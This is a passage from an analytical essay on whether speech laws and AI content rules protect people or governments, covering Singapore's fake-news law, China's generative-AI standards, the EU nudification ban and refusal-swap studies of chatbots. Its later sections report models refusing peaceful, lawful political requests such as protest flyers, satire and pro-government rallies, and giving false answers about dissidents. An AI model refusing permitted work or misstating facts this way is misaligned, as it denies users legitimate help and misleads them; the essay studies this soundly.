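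Unless many of the later cases also concerned COVID-19, the pandemic can't explain them. Ministers had invoked the Act four times by late December 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore’s fake news law*. If each of those was one case, about 50 date from April 2023 or later. The two periods are each 39 months long, so on that assumption about COVID-19, the number of cases on other subjects roughly tripled, from 17 to about 50. Ministers have used the Act less often recently. The office had already recorded 82 cases in its *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 January 2025* (2025), and it added none in the second quarter of 2026.

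The best independent count by type of recipient covers only the law's first two years. In *Dictating the Internet* (2021), the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, found that most of the 83 uses it counted had targeted politicians outside the ruling party, critics of the government and independent media. Asia Sentinel's *Singapore's 'Fake News' Law* gives a later total of 100 uses in four years, involving the heads of 13 of the 16 ministries. That total comes from a database kept by Terry Xu, editor of The Online Citizen, who is not a neutral source. Readers can check it against the official list or Kirsten Han's *POFMA Tracker*, another public database.

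More recent official statements and press reports show that at least 40 of the 146 correction directions, or roughly 27%, went to three critics of the government. The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages had received 25 by April 2026. Kenneth Jeyaretnam, an opposition politician, had received ten by March 2025, according to MHA's *Issuance of Correction Direction Under POFMA Against Kenneth Jeyaretnam* (2025). The Transformative Justice Collective, which campaigns against the death penalty, has received at least five, according to The New Paper's *5th Pofma order issued to anti-death penalty activist group*.

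Some of the timing looks suspicious too. The first order went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician, in November 2019, and by February 2020 CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore ramping up use of ‘fake news’ law against critics* (2020) had linked the orders to the coming election. Jeyaretnam's tenth direction came six weeks before the general election of May 2025. However, politicians make more claims before an election, and false ones do more damage then, so even a sincere government would issue more orders.

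In March 2026 the government went further, twice ordering The Online Citizen to publish corrections in *The Straits Times*, the country's main English-language newspaper. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information said in a joint statement with the law ministry that the site had kept publishing falsehoods even after ministers made its pages "declared online locations" in 2023 and again in 2025, and that falsehoods spread offline, where online notices don't reach (MDDI, 2026). The ministry repeated both points in an April reply to a member of parliament but gave no evidence that these articles had spread beyond the site's readers (MDDI, 2026). The site has to pay for the newspaper notices, while the rules for declared online locations forbid it to earn money from its pages. The ministry's reason may well be genuine, but an official who wanted to bankrupt the site could have given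 the same one.

Refusing to comply with an order can also be a crime. In October 2024 the home affairs ministry ordered Kokila Annamalai, an activist, to correct posts about how the state schedules executions and prosecutes drug traffickers. She refused and published an article called "I Defy". The maximum penalty for refusing without a reasonable excuse is a fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars, a year in prison or both, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Anti-death penalty activist faces Pofma Office probe for defying correction order*. In the same report, the ministry stressed that she could have challenged the order in court but hadn't. Prosecutors charged her in April 2026, and The Online Citizen's *Singapore activist Kokila Annamalai charged under POFMA over refusal to comply* (2026) says she is only the second person charged under the Act. She contested the charge in October, in what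 CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) calls the first trial of its kind.

### When the statement is about a minister's motives

The second of the newspaper orders shows the conflict of interest most clearly. On 5 March 2026 K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, answered questions in Parliament about a report by the news site Declassified UK, which had found two Singapore passport holders in Israeli military data. The Online Citizen published an analysis that called the answer "careful, precise, and notably incomplete". Three weeks later Shanmugam used his own authority under the Act to order The Online Citizen to correct six statements, including that he had deliberately given incomplete answers and that the government had held back from using its security law in order to protect relations with Israel.

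The site complied, but in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) it disputed every point. The site says that it had drawn inferences from public conduct, and that the order rewrote them as claims to know what ministers were thinking. It also quotes Shanmugam telling Parliament in 2019 that views based on accurate facts fell outside the bill.

The complaint has some merit, though less than the site suggests. Its article had also described "the response of a lawyer who knows exactly which doors to leave open". Many readers would take that to mean that Shanmugam deliberately held something back, and an order can rest on one reasonable reading. It is less clear whether readers would take it as fact or as comment, and no court seems to have decided that for this article.

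The site's other main argument is weaker. The government had said it couldn't act against Declassified UK because it couldn't verify whether the two Singaporeans had served. The site replies that a government so uncertain of the facts can't declare inferences about its own conduct false. But ministers can know why they did or didn't act without knowing whether two citizens joined a foreign army.

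Anyone can check a claim about job losses against published figures, but outsiders can only infer a minister's motives. On appeal, they have to make their case first, with only that inference to set against the minister's word. Jeyaretnam's tenth correction direction covered both kinds of claim. He had written that auxiliary police officers, who work for separate security forces, have all the powers of regular police, and the ministry could cite a published notice showing that they don't. He had also written that the government deliberately kept their pay low because it wanted to hire foreigners. The ministry answered that the officers' employers set the pay. If that is true, it refutes the claim about who sets the pay, but it answers the claim about the government's motive less directly.

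An accusation of pretext is also a claim about motive, so a minister can order a correction to it. Singapore Law Watch's *TOC issued Pofma order* reports that The Online Citizen received an order in December 2024 for alleging that the state had used POFMA to suppress dissenting views on the death penalty. In May 2020, the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Directions* (2020) announced orders against the historian Thum Ping Tjin and the site New Naratif over a video about POFMA itself. An honest government would also want to rebut such charges, but it could do so in a press release, whereas these orders made the accusers publish the denial.

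Every POFMA order comes from a minister, including those that corrected rumours about COVID-19, so that conflict of interest can't separate sincere orders from pretextual ones within Singapore. It is more informative when the minister who gives the order is the person being criticised. Even that can have an innocent explanation, since the minister in charge of a subject usually has the facts, but a colleague can give the order instead. The minister for digital development, who was also second minister for home affairs, gave the order against Jeyaretnam. The POFMA Office's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2025) records that Indranee Rajah, a minister in the Prime Minister's Office, gave one against an academic site over an article about the new prime minister. Shanmugam could probably have left the March 2026 order to someone else, although a colleague from the same cabinet is hardly independent.

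A conflict of interest is also better evidence of bias than of pretext, because a minister upset by an article may sincerely believe that it is false and damages public trust.

### Selective enforcement or selective falsehood

The government explains the lopsided list of recipients by saying that some people keep making false statements. In a joint statement, it said that The Online Citizen had challenged three directions in court and lost each time, and had not disputed 20 others. The POFMA Office adds that a correction lets people "read both versions and draw their own conclusions". The Court of Appeal held that a correction order doesn't restrict free speech at all, because the speaker can leave the post up and tell readers that the correction is being challenged.

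The court defeats are evidence that those three statements were false. The 20 unchallenged orders are weaker evidence, because going to court costs money and the site's reply of March 2026 shows that a recipient can comply with an order while rejecting it entirely. Even if all 25 statements were false, enforcement could still have been selective.

As with the Kenyan arrests, someone would need a comparison, here with the false statements that drew no order:

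enforcement ratio = (share of critics' false statements that draw an order) ÷ (share of supporters' false statements that draw an order)

A ratio near one means the government treats both groups alike, no matter how many orders the critics receive. In the invented example below, officials in two countries each issue 16 orders, 12 of them to critics.

| | Critics say more false things | Officials single out critics |
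|---|---|---|
| False statements by critics | 60 | 40 |
| Orders to critics | 12 (20%) | 12 (30%) |
| False statements by supporters | 20 | 40 |
| Orders to supporters | 4 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| Enforcement ratio | 1 | 3 |

Someone who had only the list of orders could not tell these countries apart. Singapore's official records and the independent databases are lists of orders, so they supply only one of the two numbers needed to calculate the ratio.

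A researcher could collect the other half by taking widely shared posts on the same subjects from the same months, some by critics and some by supporters, and removing the names. Fact-checkers with no tie to the state would judge each post by the court's rule that it counts as false if even one reasonable reading of it is false. They would need to apply that rule to both groups, because a strict reader can find something misleading in almost any political post. The researcher would also need to match the posts by audience size, since a minister has good reason to ignore a falsehood that few people saw. The study would have to leave out claims about motive, which the fact-checkers couldn't judge.

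A smaller study could look for false claims that both critics and supporters had repeated, and check who received an order. This would avoid any argument over whether one side's claims were more false.

Either study would omit ministers' statements unless the researcher deliberately added them. The Act lets ministers order corrections but gives their critics no equal power to make a minister attach a notice to a misleading speech. The official record therefore can't show how often the government gets things wrong.

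The public-interest condition also skews the ratio, because one of its grounds is preventing a loss of confidence in the government. That ground covers a false claim that a ministry is corrupt but not one that it is brilliantly run. Even ministers who applied it consistently would mostly correct their critics, and the ratio would be above one because of how Parliament wrote the law. To measure the ministers' own choices, the researcher would have to compare falsehoods that a minister could correct whichever side they helped, such as false claims about election candidates.

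## Rules on what AI systems may say

Kenya's and Singapore's speech laws deal mostly with people who have already posted something, whereas an AI content rule governs what a company's model may produce for any user. The features that helped with the speech laws are still worth checking: how the law defines the harm, whom it protects, who decides whether it has been broken, what the penalty is, and whether officials must obey it too. China's rules are a good place to start because regulators have published the test that a model must pass.

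### China's list of risks

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect other people's health, reputation, privacy and personal information. The article doesn't mention fraud, though the clause on fake information would cover many scams.

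The safety items in China's generative AI rules address real harms that people face in any country, such as a chatbot leaking a user's medical history. But they don't explain which services regulators check most closely. Under Article 17, a provider must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A service that couldn't sway or mobilise the public could hold millions of medical records and escape that assessment, although China's data protection law would still apply to it. Officials who worried mainly about privacy would have chosen a different trigger. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, describes this registration as a condition of operating legally and says it tests primarily for violations of the Party's core socialist values.

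A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also report users who use its service to break the law. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and criminal charges are possible under other laws. Regulators can also block foreign services that don't comply. The main restraint on officials is that they must keep the secrets of the companies they inspect.

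A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets out how companies should test their models against the list. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) divides the risks into 31 categories and describes the material a company should prepare: a library of at least 10,000 keywords, at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's output, at least 500 questions the model must refuse and at least 500 it must answer. Companies should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

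To pass, a model must give answers with none of the 31 risks at least 90% of the time. It must also refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The table multiplies the number of categories in each group by the standard's minimum for each category. Companies fill the rest of each bank as they choose.

| Group of risks | Categories | Keywords | Output questions | Must-refuse questions |
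|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion, national security and image, separatism | 3 | 600 | 150 | 60 |
| Other "core socialist values" risks, such as terrorism and obscenity | 5 | 1,000 | 250 | 100 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 | 180 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
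| Minimum for the whole bank | 31 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

Suppose a company builds question banks of the minimum size, with the minimum number of questions on other people's rights. A model that violated those rights in all 140 answers would fail 7% of the output questions and could still pass. But a model that answered all 60 of the openly political questions it was supposed to refuse would fail 12% of the bank of questions to refuse, more than twice what the standard allows.

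This doesn't prove that politics was the only motive for the standard. Discrimination gets three times as many refusal questions as the openly political categories. Keywords are also a poor way to protect privacy, since matching words can't show whether a home address is secret. But the companies' lists may be more political than the standard requires. Ball and Hackemann cite reports from 2024 that the regulator wanted 5,000 to 10,000 must-refuse prompts, and that about half of them concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The later standard requires only 12% of the questions in the smallest permitted bank to come from the three openly political categories.

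The questions that a model must answer are more revealing. They have to cover China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so to pass the exam a company needs a model that discusses the political system without saying anything on the list of risks. If a government only wanted to prevent harm, a refusal would nearly always be enough, because declining to discuss martyrs harms nobody. A more charitable explanation is that regulators didn't want nervous companies to make useless chatbots. The 5% ceiling does limit refusals, but perhaps not by much. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* points out that these questions are not public and that the companies most likely write them, so a model can pass and still refuse harmless questions close to a sensitive subject.

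It is unclear how strictly regulators apply these requirements. The question banks appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter demands while Chinese companies were releasing new models so quickly. CEIAS, however, treats the requirements as conditions of approval. Companies that must pass the exam, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the police ministry.

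The political aim of China's rules is explicit at home, but the same rules could become a pretext abroad. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official can describe political control as AI *anquan* without saying anything false. In July 2025 China published a plan for governing AI worldwide in the name of safety. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, urge democracies to judge that plan by China's domestic rules. If another government copied the keyword lists and refusal tests but dropped the words "socialist values", its citizens would see only a safety standard.

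### Rules with a narrower harm

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act, the union's main law on AI. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material.

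A company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for making such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly makes it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Someone who deploys a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

Under this rule, officials don't have to decide what is true, which is the hardest part of applying speech laws. In *Lawful but Awful*, a survey of false-information laws, Chesterman (2025) argues that a statement shouldn't be targeted just for being untrue, because what matters is the harm it does. For example, a fake nude can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake.

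Legislators also listed what the ban doesn't cover: cartoonish pictures, images of people who don't exist, medical images, and edits that don't make a picture more explicit. The ban would not apply to the AI-generated image of a coffin that got David Mokaya arrested in Kenya. It would cover a realistic nude of a prime minister, even as satire, but it gives the prime minister the same protection as a schoolgirl. AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a campaign group's policy brief from April, had supported a ban on condition that legislators defined consent precisely and excluded images of invented people, and the final text does both.

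The Act's definition of a provider, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, includes public authorities, so a ministry that released such an app would also break the law. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, that victims can complain or go to court, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

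The vaguest words are "reasonable and adequate", which could let a regulator with a grudge find one company's safeguards inadequate and excuse the same weakness in another's. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have had to comply before seeing the final version.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, is the obvious company to watch for signs of selective enforcement. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the ban followed worldwide outrage over sexual images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok. A scandal at one company is a normal reason to write a general law, but it would be suspicious if authorities fined xAI and ignored rivals whose models failed just as often. On the ban's first day, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services.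 A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. This slow enforcement would be evidence of bad faith only if it continued for some sites and not for others.

The ban also came in a package that postponed other parts of the AI Act. Some legislators may have welcomed a popular measure that made the delays easier to defend. Even so, the ban does what its supporters said it would do, and such bargaining is common in legislation whose stated reasons are genuine.

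Singapore has a similarly narrow rule in its Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, which Parliament passed in October 2024. From the formal calling of an election until polls close, nobody may publish online election advertising that uses digital manipulation to show a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did, if the result is realistic enough to believe. The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order people and platforms to take the material down.

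This law avoids two of the problems with POFMA. No minister decides whether to act against a critic, and the ban covers fakes that flatter a candidate as well as fakes that smear one, so an official who applied it consistently wouldn't mostly end up correcting the opposition. It is also an offence for a candidate to knowingly make a false declaration that a genuine clip is fake, as an embarrassed minister might be tempted to do. But the department that runs Singapore's elections is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and POFMA can still be used for everything the deepfake ban leaves out.

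### Malaysia and Kenya

In January 2026 Malaysia's communications regulator blocked Grok after people had used it to make sexual images of women and children. It restored access later that month, once Musk's companies had added safeguards. Both the block and its removal suggest a sincere motive. The harm was public and governments with very different politics reacted to it, so Malaysian officials clearly hadn't invented it. They also lifted the block when the companies dealt with the stated problem, which an official who wanted to silence Grok would have been reluctant to do.

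The block was still much broader than the harm. It cut off Grok's answers about Malaysian politics along with the images, whereas the EU's ban lets a company keep offering a chatbot that has proper safeguards. Briefly blocking a whole service may be overcautious, or it may be a regulator's only tool when a foreign company responds too slowly.

Malaysia's Online Safety Act 2025, in force since the start of 2026, puts duties on large platforms and, like China's rules, lists a mix of harms. Its two priority categories are child sexual abuse material and financial fraud, which almost everyone wants platforms to remove. Later categories cover content that may promote ill will or hostility among the public and content that may disturb public tranquillity, and a corruption story can do both. The Act therefore gives officials a sound reason for most of what they might do, but only a loose one for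 the rest. Malaysia's main online speech offence, section 233 of its communications law, is also broad, so the Act's narrow priority categories improve on it, while the last few are similarly broad.

In cases such as those of Mokaya and Harrison Mumia, Kenyan prosecutors have charged people over AI images under false-information offences written before image generators were in common use. Neither the EU's ban nor Singapore's would have covered Mokaya's picture, because it showed no nudity and did not fabricate a candidate's words or actions during an election campaign. Since the Court of Appeal struck those offences down, Kenyan legislators who want to control such images need a new rule. A ban on fake nudes would protect any Kenyan with a photograph online, while a ban on pictures that insult an office would mostly protect officeholders, so the scope legislators choose will be better evidence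 of their aims than the old Act is.

### Two contested American rules

In July 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice should be illegal. That September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. One let candidates and others sue people who maliciously spread deceptive digital content about an election in the months around the vote. The other required large platforms to block or label such content.

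That remark is some evidence of why Newsom signed the bills. It is almost no evidence of why legislators wrote them, because they had introduced both in February, months before the parody appeared. A critic who quoted it as a confession that the laws were meant to protect a political ally would be overlooking that timing.

A federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025. The platform law conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The other violated the First Amendment. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama quote the judge's conclusion that "California cannot pre-emptively sterilize political content" and report that experts expected courts to strike down Minnesota's deepfake law too.

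California's aim was close to Singapore's, but American courts apply a much stricter test to laws that restrict political speech, so losing there is weak evidence of bad motives. The drafting still differed, since California's law protected officeholders and election officials as well as candidates, and it required parodies to carry a prominent label, which tends to make them less funny.

President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" applies only to models that federal agencies buy, which must be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama write that the order opens by attacking diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, but they consider its operative sections technical and largely reasonable. A company can comply by disclosing information such as its model's specifications and evaluations.

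The order's objectionable language is in its preamble and its rules are mild, whereas the reasons given for Kenya's Act sounded better than the offences it created. The order names its political target in its title, so it is wrong to call it a pretext. A better objection is that its conditions on federal purchases could change what chatbots tell everyone, because a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. This is less likely because the rules are easy to comply with. Someone could test whether "neutrality" applies to both sides by checking whether agencies ever reject a model for leaning toward the president's views.

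A second order, from December 2025, requires the chair of the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs". A federal official will then have to decide which outputs were truthful, which is the same problem that made POFMA awkward.

### Whether a rule protects the state

The table compares these rules with the two speech laws. Its last column concerns the reputation, unity or authority of the state or its government, rather than the safety of particular people.

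| Rule | Harm | Who decides first | Main consequence | Protects the state's standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's former false-information offences | Undefined false information | Police and prosecutors | Arrest and prison | Not in so many words |
| POFMA, Singapore | False statements of fact | A minister | Correction notice | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures | Long list, from subversion to privacy | Regulators | No permission to operate | Yes |
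| EU nudification ban | Sexual images without consent | National authorities or the AI Office | Fine | No |
| Singapore's election deepfake ban | Realistic fakes of candidates | The Returning Officer | Removal and a fine or prison | No |
| Malaysia's Online Safety Act | List, from child abuse to public disorder | The communications regulator | Fine | Partly |
| California's law on spreading deepfakes | Deceptive election content | A court | Lawsuit | Partly |
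| US order on "woke AI" | Ideological bias | The agency buying the model | Lost contract | No |

A clause that protects the state's standing deserves more suspicion than a vague word, because a government can prevent fraud, sexual abuse and fake polling dates without such a clause. The clause also gives officials a lawful reason to act against their critics. But it may be common in sincere laws too. Chesterman found that false-information laws most often focus on national security in a broad sense, and some of the governments that passed them surely feared foreign manipulation. Eight rules are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio for the clause.

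### Rankings of free expression in AI policy

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research group based at Vanderbilt University, examined AI policy in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China. Of the six, it ranked the United States the most protective of free expression and China the least.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who helped to write the group's report, explain that the comparison covers general AI laws as well as rules on copyright, defamation, disinformation, hate speech and explicit material. It measures how much speech a country's rules allow, not how honest its officials are about their reasons, so a sincere ban could lower a country's score while a well-hidden pretext left it unchanged. The two also want other countries to protect lawful but contentious speech as the First Amendment does. Someone who thinks hate speech should be illegal might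 rank the same six places differently.

Their examples are more useful than the ranks. Colorado's AI law, as they describe it, exempts chatbots from some duties if their terms of use forbid "harmful" content, but doesn't define the word. European companies must reduce "negative effects on society as a whole", and a Brazilian bill has similarly vague requirements. China's regulators and courts rely on vague terms such as "social order". Top-ranked and bottom-ranked governments both use vague wording, so it is as weak a sign of pretext here as it was in the speech laws.

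They also report that national regulators in Europe have criticised chatbots for "biased" voting advice and for content "offensive" to government officials. An honest electoral authority would have good reason to object to biased voting advice. The complaint about offending officials is harder to justify on safety grounds, and it came from a region with a good reputation for free speech.

### Where the comparison with speech laws fails

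Kenyan police could arrest Mokaya only after he posted the picture, whereas a company that filters its model prevents such a picture from being made. In that respect, a content rule resembles the website-blocking power that Kenya's High Court struck down. Readers in Singapore can usually compare a disputed post with the government's correction, but someone whose chatbot declines to answer has nothing to compare.

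How easily an outsider can detect a restriction on what a model says depends on how the company applies it. Ball and Hackemann write that a company can filter the training data, adjust the model after that training, or screen questions and answers while people use it. Screening is cheap and often visible, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. For example, when China Media Project asked Chinese models about a bullying incident that had led to protests, its queries were interrupted. Filtering the data is expensive but has a much deeper effect, because a model can't describe an event it never learned about unless someone supplies the facts later. Users may think the model is simply ignorant and never suspect that a government wanted the information left out.

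Speech laws also give the people they are used against a chance to challenge them in court, as Mokaya and The Online Citizen did. When a model refuses a question, the person asking hasn't been accused of anything and may have no right to challenge the rule. The company could challenge it but has little reason to, since it might lose its permission to operate over a forbidden answer, while an unnecessary refusal annoys one customer. It will therefore tend to refuse more than the law requires, which makes its refusals poor evidence of the government's motives.

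A government can sometimes get what it wants from a company without making a rule. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its limits on what users could say. When a reporter asked Trump whether this was a response to his threats against Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, he answered "Probably." If a company makes such a change without an order or statute, there is no legal text to check for vague terms and nothing to appeal.

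Speech laws are also easier to count than AI content rules. Chesterman found that the number of countries with laws against false information online rose from 37 in 2016 to 102 in 2023. He counted the laws that legislatures and governments had adopted, but didn't measure how officials used them. The same method would miss most of what matters in an AI content rule. China's short clause on socialist values means little in practice until a company turns it into thousands of keywords. No legislature votes on these keywords, which CEIAS says are not public and which may change every week. POFMA has its faults, but Singapore does publish a list of the orders it issues under that law.

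Researchers can run controlled tests on a chatbot that they can't run on the police, such as asking the same question a thousand times with a different politician's name each time. Desmarais (2026), in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, reports on a study in which Chinese models refused or misanswered political questions more often than other models did. The same approach would make selective enforcement easier to detect, because someone could give every company's model the same prompts, count the violations, and check whether regulators punished equal failures equally.

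A refusal can be hard to trace to the rule that caused it. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models censored themselves when people wrote to them in Simplified Chinese. The models' developers may not have intended this. The models had learned from Chinese text that the Chinese government had already shaped, so its censorship reached users in countries where it could not give orders.

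## Testing whether a model's refusals protect people or a government

Researchers can find out whom a refusal protects by making the same request about different governments, even though the rule behind the refusal can be hard to trace. A safety rule should treat these requests alike. For example, advice on rigging a ballot does as much harm in one country as in another, so a model that withholds it for one should withhold it for both. If the model refuses only when the request concerns a particular government, preventing harm can't be the whole reason.

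A *referent swap* tests this by giving a model the same request with only the country or person named in it changed.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta pays into. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models, eight of them American, on five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The models treated the two groups almost equally when asked to justify violence against the authorities or write a limerick endorsing it, refusing 92% of requests for the first group and 94% for the second. But when asked for protest flyers and satirical poems, they refused 34% of requests for the first group and 14% for the second.

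### Counting refusals

The simplest approach is to count how often a model refuses political questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones, some from 2023 and some from 2025, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%.

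Pan and Xu then checked whether the Chinese models were more prone to refuse in general or less capable. Thirty of the questions concerned topics that people in China may discuss fairly openly, and on those the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. Models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so Chinese-language text can't account for the whole gap.

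Counting only refusals misses false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models.

A model's overall refusal rate can also hide which topics it refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that in the summer of 2025 DeepSeek refused fewer English requests than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2.5% versus 3.9%), but the topics DeepSeek refused most included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. Some answers counted as refusals aren't political. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted some answers as refusals when the model had only said that it didn't know the politician.

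Pan and Xu asked only about China, so their results can't show whether DeepSeek would have answered equally awkward questions about another government. Testing that requires replacing China with another government in the questions.

### One request in three places

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap test on ten models. Four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were small models whose weights anyone can download.

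They wrote requests on 18 policy topics, such as pensions and voter identification, and varied three things independently:

- the place, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional locale;
- whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to write something alone;
- whether the user supported or opposed the government's policy.

Each model received 18 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 political requests and 12 requests about non-political matters, such as a charity book drive, for a total of 2,280 across the ten models.

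In one request, an ordinary citizen wants help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in two cities to show support for a new minimum-wage policy. Different versions set the strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the invented Riverton and Oakvale. Only the cities and the name of the government change.

The table gives the results in English. The last column shows how much more often the models refused when the user wanted to organise others.

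| Models | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Gap in points | Effect of organising, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 | +19 |
| All four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 62 | +27 |
| All four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 23 | +15 |
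| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 15 | +43 |

Kimi received 72 political requests about each kind of place. It refused 61 about China and 8 about foreign democracies. If general caution explained all its refusals, the two numbers should have been about the same. At least 53 of the 61 Chinese requests that it refused were therefore ones it answered when they named a democracy instead. As a formula:

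share of refusals that depend on the country = (refusal rate for China − refusal rate abroad) ÷ refusal rate for China

The gap in points shows how much help users lose. Dividing it by the model's refusals about China gives a share that shows how poorly general caution explains those refusals. The share is 87% for Kimi (53 ÷ 61) but only 38% for Doubao, which refused 71 requests about China and 44 about democracies, so general caution could explain most of Doubao's refusals. The American models refused far less, but their share is 100% because they answered every request about a democracy.

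The fictional towns tested whether models refuse requests simply because they name a place. The Chinese models refused 28.5% of requests about these towns, close to their rate for democracies, so the difference came from naming China.

Two AI reviewers labelled the answers. When people labelled a sample of 480, the gap survived, at 77% for China and 22% for democracies.

In Chinese, however, the Chinese models' gap shrank to about 18 points, partly because they more often gave heavily qualified help or pointed users to official channels without openly refusing. Such answers made up 23% of the total in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting partial help as a refusal raises the Chinese-language gap to 32 points, still about half the English gap. An auditor who tested these models in only one language, or counted only outright refusals, could badly misjudge them.

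### Refusing to help the government's supporters

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could help people act together. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models draw the same line. These are the refusal rates for the four Chinese models in English, with all three places combined:

| | User supports the government | User opposes the government |
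|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Opposing the government raised refusals by 15 points on average, and organising others raised them by 27.

The 53.7% is the most revealing figure in the study. Neither preventing violence nor suppressing criticism explains refusing to help with a rally that the user describes as peaceful and lawful and that praises the government, for example by applauding a pension plan. But a government that fears any crowd it didn't call has a reason to prevent even a friendly one, because the people who organised it could later organise a protest.

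The figure includes requests about democracies and fictional towns, so it doesn't measure how often the models refused to help with pro-government rallies in China. Organising had no effect on DeepSeek's refusals, so the pattern comes from the other three Chinese models. Organising also raised refusals by 8 points for non-political events. The increase was about 19 points larger for political events, but with only four models, the stricter of two statistical tests couldn't rule out chance (p = 0.26).

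The American models' refusals depended more on which side the user took. The published figures imply that they refused about two-thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government's policies and a little under a quarter of requests to organise in support of them.

The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests to write criticism that involved no organising. They could usually distinguish such criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify most of the requests about organising in China. The models' refusals may be this broad because companies tend to refuse more than the law requires.

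### Removing the politics from a request

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate safety from censorship without using a swap. They gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries, and half came from a list of questions sensitive in China, which an AI model had rewritten to suit other countries.

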